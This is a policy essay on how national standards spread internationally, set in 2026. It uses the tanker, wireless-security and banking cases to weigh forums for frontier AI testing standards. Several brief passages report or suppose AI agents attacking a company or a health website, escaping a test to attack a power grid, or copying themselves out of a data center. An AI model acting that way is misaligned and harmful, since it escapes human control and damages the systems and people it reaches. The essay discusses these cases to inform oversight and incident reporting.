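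The US Coast Guard recognised that the law would affect shipping everywhere, and in November 1990 the United States proposed an international version to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. An IMO committee approved a draft for circulation in July 1991 and adopted the rule on 6 March 1992, 19 months after Congress passed the law. Such amendments take effect unless more than a third of the countries in the pollution treaty object by a deadline, as MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* explains, so a government that did nothing helped the rule to pass.

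But the other countries made important changes. They let shipbuilders replace the double hull with a mid-deck, a horizontal deck that divides the cargo tanks so that, if the bottom tears, the pressure of the sea helps keep the oil in. An IMO study had found that the two designs would spill equivalent amounts of oil in total. The US delegation objected that nobody had yet built a mid-deck tanker. The American law also had a different timetable for old ships, and it covered vegetable oil, which the international rule for oil did not.

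The United States therefore never simply accepted the rule it had proposed. In December 1992 it declared that the rule would not bind it without its express approval, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995). It made similar declarations about revised versions in Coast Guard notices in 2002 and 2006. Shipowners could mostly cope with this because the Coast Guard had adopted the same hull dimensions as the IMO, so a double-hull tanker, unlike a mid-deck tanker, could satisfy both sets of rules.

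The National Research Council estimated that a double-hull tanker cost 9% to 17% more to build than a single-hull one. Replacing the world's roughly 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than building and running new single-hull ships, or roughly ten cents per barrel of oil.

Moving quickly also caused technical problems. Some new double-hull ships had a single cargo tank spanning the ship's full width. They met every rule, but in an accident they would on average spill about twice as much oil as double-hull ships with divided tanks. Four of the 19 designs the council examined could become unstable while loading or unloading. The guidelines for the inside of the ship dated from the time of single hulls. The council criticised the United States for leading on the mandate but not on the technical rules needed to make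 it work.

The rule's effect on pollution in its early years is also unclear. Oil spills in US waters fell between 1991 and 1995, but the rule did not require any single-hull tankers to be retired until 1995. The council gave more credit to shipowners' fear of the financial consequences of a spill and to better inspections.

After the tanker *Erika* sank off the coast of France in December 1999, IMO members tightened the timetable in 2001 and again in 2003, according to the IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*. By then other countries were using the international rule to respond to their own disasters.

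### China's wireless security standard

Wi-Fi's original encryption, WEP, was weak, and China had good reason to want something better. In May 2003 it issued two standards based on its own method, WAPI, and made them compulsory for wireless equipment from 1 December. The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, was already working on a replacement for WEP called 802.11i. According to the Consortium Standards Bulletin, foreign companies pointed out at the time that China could have joined that work or first proposed WAPI as an international standard.

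In December 2003 China published a list of Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work with. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) describes the response from the perspective of the American technology industry, for which Rollins lobbied. Companies asked Washington for help, and in March 2004 the State Department, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative jointly wrote to two Chinese vice premiers. They argued that WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, would cut China off from the world market and that forcing foreign companies to transfer technology appeared to break China's WTO commitments. Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter in April.

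China had already moved the deadline to June 2004, and on 21 April it postponed the requirement indefinitely. It also promised to revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

China then tried the route that had worked for BS 7799. In October 2005 it submitted a revised WAPI for a fast-track ballot, at the same time as 802.11i. InformationWeek reported that when voting closed in March 2006, 86% of members supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* puts support for WAPI at eight of 25 members, also far short of a majority.

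Some members commented that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process and had not disclosed some of the technology, including security algorithms. This was a serious objection because outside experts cannot check the security of an algorithm they have never seen. These members also worried that WAPI would not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment.

The Chinese developers accused the IEEE of misleading voters, said they had 49 pieces of evidence, and blamed Intel's dominance of wireless standards, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. They were right that the rival family of standards started with an advantage. Foreign companies had already built a great deal of equipment around it, and any newcomer would have struggled to replace it. Some ISO members also said they had faced intense lobbying during the five months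 of voting.

China continued to support WAPI at home. Lenovo, Huawei and the country's four big telecom operators joined an alliance to promote it, and in November 2008 an ISO/IEC committee was again circulating a paper on the option of making WAPI an international standard.

### What the successful rules had in common

| | BS 7799 | Bank capital | Double hulls | WAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power of the first mover | Modest | Very large: New York and London were leading financial centres | Very large: about 30% of seaborne oil | Large, but its companies also needed foreign markets |
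| Number of producers affected | Any organisation that chose to take part | Internationally active banks in about a dozen countries at first | Owners of about 3,000 single-hull tankers | Makers of Wi-Fi chips and equipment |
| Maturity of the technique | Common security practices | Years of use in Britain | Known but uncommon: 4% of tankers in 1990 | New, and partly secret |
| Existing forum | ISO and the IEC | Basel Committee | IMO | The IEEE, ISO and the IEC, which China approached after its mandate |
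| Cost of divergence | Low: duplicate audits | High: banks under stricter rules lose business | High: a ship cannot serve every port | High, mostly for China: equipment that does not work elsewhere |
| Time to an international text | 5 years for the advice, 10 for the auditable part | 18 months from the pact | 19 months from the law | Rejected after almost 3 years |

Market power alone does not explain why other countries' rules became international and China's wireless rules did not. Britain's information security rules succeeded even though Britain had little market power in that industry, much less than China had in wireless equipment.

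The American tanker law and WAPI both began with a large country making its own rule compulsory for foreign suppliers. A shipyard in Korea could build a double hull to published dimensions without sharing anything with an American competitor, whereas WAPI would have required a foreign chip maker to work with a designated Chinese company and use algorithms it could not freely examine. Governments have much less reason to resist a foreign rule if their companies can comply on the same terms as everyone else.

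The first movers also took their texts to an international body early or let others change them. The United States went to the IMO three months after passing its law, and it presented its pact with Britain as a proposal for consultation. China, by contrast, went to ISO more than two years after announcing its mandate, when the dispute had already reached the White House.

### How frontier AI compares

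In 1990 the United States was a customer for tanker services, so foreign shipowners had to meet its rules to do business there. It also has a great deal of market power in frontier AI, but mainly as a supplier. An American condition on frontier models would therefore mostly bind American companies, and people in other countries could benefit from the tests without their governments adopting a standard. A tanker also has to come into port, where an inspector can turn it away, while anyone abroad can download and run an open-weight model.

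*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the market power of many countries. An international body would certify countries, and its members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. The paper suggests that a small group of states might have to start, partly because the option of a smaller agreement could help a wider group to agree. The 1987 US–UK banking pact worked in much this way. But Japanese banks wanted to do business in London and New York, whereas China's AI companies have a large market at home. If Oatley and Nabors are right that the Basel Accord depended on pressure, a US–UK pact on AI would affect China much less than the banking pact affected Japan.

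Pressure also needs a deadline to work. Tanker owners knew from August 1990 which ships the United States would refuse, and banks knew they had to meet the 8% capital requirement by the end of 1992. Hassabis's proposal begins with a voluntary phase of unknown length, during which a developer in another country has little reason to prepare.

Agreement should be easier to reach for frontier AI than it was for tankers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and there were thousands of tankers. But one laboratory that released a dangerous open-weight model could undo much of what the others had achieved, while the Basel Accord could work even if a few small banks ignored it.

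Methods for measuring risk are less mature in frontier AI than in these other industries. The Bank of England had calculated its ratio for years before bringing it to Washington, but nobody has comparable experience testing whether a model can help with biological weapons. Even for hacking, a model's score in the institutes' joint exercise depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. An international limit written today might repeat the mistake made with tankers, some of which met every rule but would still have performed badly in an accident.

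Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal standards bodies should handle well-established issues, which they call "trailing-edge", and leave detailed technical specifications for the frontier to faster organisations. The ISO route already works to some extent for the management of AI companies. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, much as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security, and some companies have begun to use it. Most international AI standards have had little uptake, though. Roberts and Ziosi note that in some industries a few large buyers can make their suppliers get certified, but so many kinds of business use AI models that no group of customers has that influence.

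The pace of change makes the problem worse. International bodies adopted the information-security advice and the tanker rule about 10 to 16 months after receiving the proposals, and adopted the bank rule 18 months after the pact. Banks then had more than four years to comply, and tanker owners had even longer. A US test that changed every quarter would go through about six versions in 18 months. An international text on frontier AI would probably have to cover things that change more slowly, such as how to run a test, how to report an incident and what evidence a developer must keep. A smaller group could then update the tasks and limits.

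The closest equivalent to the Basel Committee as a forum is probably the network of AI institutes. Both bring together technical officials who can work out a method without negotiating a treaty. But the Basel supervisors had been meeting three or four times a year for over a decade before the pact, and they could impose the result on their own banks, while most AI institutes have no such power. A joint method from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute would be a plausible first step, as long as Washington kept letting the British test American models.

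Differences between national rules cause fewer problems for AI than they did for tankers or Wi-Fi, because a developer can run one test for the US and another for the EU, even if this is wasteful. But Kapstein's example of the two banks still applies. If one country requires three months of testing and another requires none, the second country's developers can release their models sooner and take customers from the first country's developers. Careful governments therefore have a strong reason to want a common minimum, while a government that wants its own companies to catch up has a reason to refuse.

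The comparison with banks and ships is weakest on national security. American supervisors benefited from safer Japanese banks because a large bank failure in Tokyo could spread to New York. But a government that sees AI as a source of military power may want its rival's models to be less capable, and may suspect that a safety test is a way to learn its secrets or slow its progress. Rival governments still share some interests, since neither would want a terrorist group to use a model to make a pathogen. A narrow standard on such dangers therefore seems more likely to spread than a broad one.

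WAPI is in some ways the closest parallel. It addressed a real security weakness, but it relied on undisclosed technology and favoured Chinese companies. The US order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks, and three American developers are planning the Standards Authority. If the US asked other countries to adopt tests that they could not examine and that those developers had helped to write, it would invite the objections that American officials and companies raised against China in 2004.

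### Whether the famous cases mislead

Three successes and one failure cannot show how likely an American AI standard is to spread. People remember the Basel Accord and the double-hull rule because they spread, but most national rules never become international, and few historians write about those. Suppose that countries with large markets had sought international adoption of 100 rules and only ten had been adopted. Someone who studied just those ten might conclude that a large market makes a rule likely to spread, even though the other 90 rules also came from countries with large markets.

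They can still provide some evidence about causes, because parts of the same case turned out differently. Before 1990, US efforts to improve tanker design through the IMO led to international rules on separate ballast tanks, but not to a requirement for double hulls. The IMO adopted that requirement only after the United States had decided to exclude single-hull ships from its waters. The country and the forum were the same both times, which makes it more likely that the market access condition mattered. But the *Exxon Valdez* spill had also changed opinion, so the US law may explain only part of the change.

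Bank capital rules developed in a similar way. The Basel Committee had been working for two years on how to measure capital when the pact appeared, and it produced a full draft 11 months later. The pact probably sped up this work, although the committee may have been close to a result anyway.

The 2006 ballot is the cleanest comparison because the same members voted on WAPI and a rival wireless security standard at the same time. The rival won. It had an open process and a large base of existing equipment, and WAPI had neither, so we cannot tell from the vote which advantage mattered more. An American frontier test based on classified benchmarks would have only the second advantage, because the world's most widely used models would already have taken it but foreign experts could not check it.

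## Choosing where the international standard is made

A US body with a good test could send it to ISO, agree on it with other governments' AI institutes, build a new US-led forum, or take it to the kind of international institution that 22 political leaders proposed in September 2026. The choice largely determines who has a say in the standard. China has a vote at ISO but is not in the institutes' network, and neither China nor the United States signed the leaders' statement.

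### The formal route through ISO and the IEC

ISO and the IEC develop AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, where every national delegation has an equal vote. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, describes it as the most active and best-established body in the field. The obvious alternatives have worse problems. Participants in the IEEE are disproportionately American. Critics of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, say its loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large US companies left the agency because of this.

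A national proposal normally goes through five stages before ISO and the IEC publish it:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members decide whether to start the project | Two-thirds of the votes, and at least five countries that promise to send experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | National delegations comment on the draft, usually for 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote if consensus is in doubt |
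| Enquiry | All national members may vote: 8 weeks for translation, then 12 for voting | Two-thirds of the committee's active members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text for about 8 weeks; they can skip this if the enquiry led to no technical changes | The same majorities as at the enquiry stage |

Abstentions don't count, and the limit on negative votes is often harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. Suppose 30 countries, all active members of the committee, vote on an American draft. If 22 vote in favour and eight against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because 27% of the votes are negative. China would therefore need seven other countries to block such a draft. A determined delegation can also cause long delays without winning any vote, because the committee is supposed to resolve serious objections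 before it moves on.

Committees usually plan on 18, 24 or 36 months for the whole process. The fast track that Britain used for its information-security standard goes straight to the enquiry stage. That takes about five months, plus the time the committee needs to deal with comments.

An American standards committee called INCITS has already started on a text that could take this route. It opened a project on the risks of frontier AI in June 2026, about a month before Hassabis published his essay, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part, and the Frontier Model Forum supports the work. INCITS also prepares the American position for SC 42, so the people who write the US text would be well placed to defend it abroad.

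The project is a framework for managing risk over a model's whole life, including cyber and biological threats. It will probably cover things like when a developer should test and how it should respond to a bad result, but it is less likely to set a pass mark for something like the weapons trial. Leaving out a pass mark should help it win votes, as it probably did for the first part of the British standard, but a government that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous would still need a test. If INCITS finished at the end of 2027 and the United States used the fast track, an international text could appear in late 2028.

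The best argument for ISO is that even countries that are outvoted have had a vote, so a government in Nairobi or Brasília could adopt the result without appearing to take instructions from Washington. The 2024 policy brief rates a forum with SC 42's broad membership high on legitimacy but low on expertise and responsiveness (how quickly it can adapt to new developments). Committees typically revise a standard only every five years, though they can start sooner, and they wait for members to propose work rather than setting their own agenda. ISO and the IEC also charge for most of their standards, which adds a cost for small laboratories expected to follow them.

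The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped set up, is meant to make such standards usable. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, hosts it. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to assess a model's hacking abilities by suitable methods, and an Appia specification could then list the evidence an outside assessor should ask for. OpenAI wants the specifications to be modular, so that evidence about a model can be reused when another company builds a product on it. A hospital's software supplier might then not have to repeat every test the model's developer had already passed.

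Appia can update its specifications without waiting for a ballot of national delegations, which makes it faster than ISO. But the specifications determine much of a standard's strictness. If 30 countries agree that testing must be "suitable" and a foundation that a leading developer helped to create decides what that means, the countries have left the harder decision to the foundation. Governments would need to check the specifications as carefully as the standard itself, or have their own AI institutes help write them.

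### The network of government AI institutes

Those institutes already have their own forum. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and the UK became its coordinator. It now aims to improve the science of testing AI and to build internationally recognised methods.

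The network works much faster than ISO. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, and had completed their first guidance document by their July meeting in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the guidance. An evaluator should first define the test's purpose and choose benchmarks to match. The guidance then covers the settings and scoring rules that make two evaluations comparable, how to draw out a model's full abilities, how to keep logs, and how to find faults in a test.

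If London and Seoul had followed the same detailed rules on these points, a disagreement between their results would be much easier to explain. They don't need a treaty to adopt such rules, since each institute can decide how to run its own tests. The members could also agree on a common incident form, write tasks together or exchange results, as long as developers' confidentiality agreements and national secrecy laws allowed it. But joining the network gives an institute no new powers over developers, and agreeing on how to measure the success rate at hacking doesn't settle whether a rate of 20% is too high.

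Individual members have started to address some of the harder questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details such as biological test questions and successful ways around a model's safeguards. France's institute recommends that an institute with little money first identify the decision a test would inform, and begin with light tests to see whether anything needs a closer look. This advice matters for a standard that countries such as Kenya are supposed to be able to use.

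Besides its resemblance to the Basel Committee, the strongest argument for the network is that its institutes employ people to test frontier models. The 2024 policy brief rated a similar group, the governments that signed a declaration at the Seoul AI summit, high on expertise and responsiveness but low on legitimacy, and suggested that it could set safety thresholds for frontier models. Since then, the network has narrowed its mandate to measurement, so it now looks less likely to produce a common threshold.

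Its membership is also a problem. China, India and Brazil are outside, and Kenya is the only African member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Every government pursues its interests in such forums, but few say so this openly. A country that wants good relations with Beijing may hesitate to adopt guidance presented this way, even if the guidance is purely technical. The members could reduce the problem by taking their methods to ISO after trying them out, as Singapore is doing with its proposed testing standard.

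### A forum led by Washington

Neither ISO nor the network gives a reluctant country much reason to join. In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum that would offer one by making AI technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Altman wanted it to set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, oversee the AI laboratories and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

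This would use America's strength as a supplier, because the forum could keep American models out of countries that refused to join. Governments that joined would get the best models for their hospitals, companies and cyber defences.

Besides the quality of the models, supporters can point to the US government's advantages. OpenAI's *blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. Some dangerous capabilities are very hard to test without these resources. The government also showed that it can control access when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June.

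That episode also gives other countries good reason to be wary. Anyone who depended on those models lost them through a decision they had no part in, and joining a US-led forum would not necessarily have protected them. Countries have alternatives to American models, too. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, The Indian Express). He said the company chose that model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. If the conditions for getting American models are too demanding, more users will turn to Chinese ones.

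Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. The IAEA helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology and inspects their facilities, which resembles the bargain he has in mind. But both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start, and attracting one superpower to a body led by the other would be much harder. Inspection would also be harder for AI, because outsiders can see very little when a company trains a model in a data center, as SiliconANGLE notes, whereas inspectors can visit an enrichment plant.

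OpenAI made a narrower proposal in September. It wants the United States to lead work on technical standards for frontier AI, including for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build their successors. The standards could cover how to measure capabilities and progress towards self-improvement, how people should oversee automated research, and how to classify and report incidents. AI institutes and other technical bodies would do much of the work. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI stressed that the standards would not automatically create licences, mandatory pre-release reviews or approval requirements.

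This makes the plan easier for governments to accept. The United States could join without agreeing to a global regulator, and Australia could use the same measurements in a mandatory law. The plan might also be the quickest of the US-led options, because the institutes have already done some of the work. OpenAI's list of possible partners includes India, which is not in NAAIMES, so the effort might extend beyond the present network.

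The drawback is that a measurement has no effect unless somebody is required to act on it. OpenAI has separately promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. If all the institutes agreed that a model had reached the level at which development should stop, but no government had the power to act on that finding, the developer would have to stop voluntarily while its competitors might carry on. OpenAI's technical standards would be valuable for showing that the limit had been crossed, but somebody else would have to enforce the stop.

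### A new political institution

Many governments want an institution that could bring countries together at that moment. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, made up of the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister.

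The other European countries are Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Five of the ten members of the institute network are on the list, counting the EU.

The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

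Stubb personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN system. He left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He wants to build momentum and eventually bring in the United States and China. Støre thinks the G7 and the G20 could advance the discussion with more focus than the UN. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause in AI development, which probably made it easier for leaders to sign.

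The case for a political institution is that some decisions about frontier AI are not technical. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is acceptable to people in Kenya. An institution with broad membership could make that decision more legitimately than a company or a committee of engineers. It could also consider questions outside a standards body's remit, such as what happens if one country ignores a limit that other countries follow.

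So far, though, the leaders have agreed only on the need to explore the idea. As Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the statement is not binding, does not create an agency, and does not specify the thresholds at which states should meet. Governments would still have to negotiate all of that. Verification would be especially difficult, because inspectors would need access to data centers in countries that have not signed.

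Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has discussed another possibility with fellow leaders, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on the issue internationally, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed mainly to domestic legislation, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The proposed board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but members review how well each has carried them out. A similar board for AI could regularly publish reports on which governments were keeping their promises, without needing a treaty. It would be less useful in an emergency unless its members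 had already agreed on what to do.

### The Paris Call

France tried to turn some of these ideas into commitments that companies would sign too. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, in person and by video, on 9 November. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had backed the September statement.

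Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta didn't sign either, so Hassabis's employer is not part of the most concrete international agreement on frontier standards since his essay.

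The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes the main commitments:

- Evaluations will pay special attention to loss of control and to misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and will build on the institute network's work.
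- Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have a way to shut the models down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

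The repository could be the most useful of these for a country without its own testers. Officials in such a country now have to search through company reports and institute blogs that describe tests in different ways. If the results were in one place and one format, the officials could at least see which models had undergone which tests and what was missing, such as a test in their own language.

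The signatories left the difficult choices for later, and there are no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that the agreement lacked means of enforcement. The French presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Sanae Takaichi, took part but did not sign. Burnham wants to put AI high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

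The G20's great advantage over the meeting in Paris would be that both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing want

| Forum | United States | China | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Votes through its national body | Votes through its national body | Send experts through national delegations |
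| Institute network | Member | Not a member | Work with individual institutes |
| Altman's forum (proposed) | Leader | No role specified | Would be under the forum's oversight |
| September Call | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not among the signatories |
| Paris Call | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed; Google and Meta did not |

The Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that Americans' elected representatives should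 regulate on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

Kratsios's position allows some cooperation. He said the UN should focus on sharing best practices and helping countries build their own capacity. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported that he rejected global governance in February at a session on American AI exports, where he also urged countries to use the best available technology rather than wait until they could build everything themselves. The administration therefore wants American AI to spread worldwide but does not want an international body to govern it. A common testing method could help American AI spread by giving foreign customers more confidence in it.

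The best argument for the American position is that a global regulator could easily do harm. Its officials might understand the technology poorly, and a rule that suited nearly 200 governments could take years to write and be just as hard to correct. Authoritarian governments could also use the regulator to promote controls on speech. Kratsios told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and nobody yet understands frontier models well. However, these risks are at least as good a reason to keep an international institution narrow and flexible as to have none. Several national regulators have the same gaps in their knowledge and have regulated anyway.

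China presents itself as the defender of the UN. Xinhua's *China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance* (2026) reports that in April China's envoy in Vienna, Li Song, called the UN the main channel for governing AI. President Xi Jinping has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with support for developing countries. Representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended a Chinese briefing at the UN on 31 July, according to 24 часа's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026).

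At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised major powers that form exclusive technology groups and press other countries to choose their products over China's. He warned that this could fragment technical standards and make systems incompatible, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In November he again argued against technological barriers and against defining national security too broadly.

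Fu makes a good point about fragmentation, because China has little reason to use the tests of a club that excludes it. But China's position also serves its own interests. It has more to gain from a forum where developing countries have votes than from one where Washington sets the agenda, and a rule against technological barriers would help it buy the advanced chips that the United States restricts. General support for the UN also commits it to very little. A better test of China's position would be whether it let foreign evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model.

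The US and Chinese governments have found one subject they can work together on, AI safety. Senior officials met on 20 September, four days before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi, and promised more talks on the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the outcome of that period as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

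Incidents are a sensible place for rivals to start cooperating. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick and credible warning could prevent a dangerous response, and either government could send one without revealing how its best models work. The 2024 policy brief also suggested that a group including both countries would suit standards for incident response and recovery, because these standards build trust and set a basic level of safety.

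A deal between two governments doesn't automatically help other countries. Australia needed to know about the OpenAI agent in its health website as much as China would have. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei proposed notifying countries of incidents that matter for global security, alongside narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. If Washington and Beijing published the definition and reporting form they used with each other, other countries could adopt them without joining the deal.

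### Can an American standard spread without American support for global rules?

On an optimistic view, countries can share a standard without sharing a regulator. The US government objects to an international body with authority over American companies. ISO has no such authority, and the US vote there goes through ANSI, a private organisation. Guidance from the institutes is not binding either. If Canada wrote an American test into Canadian law, it would be regulating for its own people, as Kratsios told other governments to do.

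The double-hull rule for oil tankers spread even though the United States did not agree to be bound by the international version. This offers some support for the idea that an American standard can spread even though Washington rejects global control.

But Congress had already made double hulls compulsory in American waters, so foreign governments knew that the United States was committed to the requirement. No federal law requires a frontier model to pass a safety test. If another government made the American test mandatory, its own companies would reasonably ask why they had to pass a test that was voluntary for their American competitors.

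A second problem is how to change the standard. Suppose the US body drops a test because American companies find it too expensive, while Japan and Germany think it is essential. Without a common institution, Japan and Germany can either follow the Americans or keep the old test, which would begin to split the shared standard. Trump also describes AI as a race that the United States must win, so other countries may suspect that Washington would relax a test whenever it seemed to slow American companies down.

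The optimistic answer seems right for methods of testing and reporting, where the United States already works with nine other members of the network. It is much less convincing for limits on what models may do, and for inspections to check whether countries respect those limits. A shared limit requires governments to accept that others may sometimes block what they want to do, and the Trump administration has ruled that out.

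### Is an agreement worth having without the United States or China?

Supporters of a smaller agreement can argue that waiting for both countries gives each of them a veto. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that medium-sized economies may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid foreign frontier models, but that if they adopt them, the countries that control the models can restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for themselves. The memo proposes that these economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive models together.

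A group like this could also pool its testers and its buying power, which would be cheaper and faster than building a frontier model. The September signatories include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, which already has binding powers over developers that sell in the EU. A company would hesitate to ignore a standard that all of them used to choose models for their hospitals and ministries. The Paris Call shows that American companies may sign an international agreement when their government will not. If a serious accident changed opinion in Washington or Beijing, having a tested text ready would help.

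The case against such a group is that it would have the least control where the danger may be greatest. If a model escapes during training in Texas or copies itself out of a data center in Inner Mongolia, an agreement between Canada and Finland cannot stop it. A strict test could also delay the models that member countries need for cyber defence, while attackers elsewhere use them immediately. And if the medium-sized countries built a competitive frontier model, they would add another developer to the race that many of them want to make safer.

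An agreement can still be useful even if it only gives its members better information. For that purpose, the United States' absence would probably do more damage than China's. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so institutes abroad can download and test them without asking anyone, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. They cannot download the leading closed models from American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to let independent experts evaluate theirs, but Britain's experience in September suggests that the White House could tell them to wait.

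## Getting one country's results accepted in another

If the White House can tell foreign testers to wait, other governments will sometimes have only an American result to go on. Even when every institute has access, ten countries running the same biological trial will tie up scarce experts and learn much the same thing. Recognition agreements are meant to avoid this duplication. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe recognition as a transfer of authority from the country importing a product to the country it comes from, on conditions both have agreed.

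### The steps of an agreement

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States covers goods such as radio equipment and medicines, but its procedure would suit AI testing quite well. For example, the United States and South Korea could follow it for the hypothetical weapons trial with novices.

The two governments would first settle the scope. Under the 1998 agreement, each side accepts the other's test results but not its standards. If the US limit were five percentage points and the South Korean limit two, an American laboratory that measured a three-point gap would report a pass for the United States and a fail for South Korea. South Korea would save the cost of a trial and keep its own limit. But the trial would have to be big enough to test against the stricter limit. Reliably detecting a two-point gap takes more than 3,800 people in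 each group, compared with nearly 700 for a five-point gap, so the governments would also have to agree on who pays for the extra volunteers.

Next, each government names the laboratories it considers competent. The other government has 60 days to accept or oppose a laboratory, and can take 30 more days to check evidence against it. The government that named a laboratory has to keep auditing it, and the other government can send its officials to join the audits if both governments agree.

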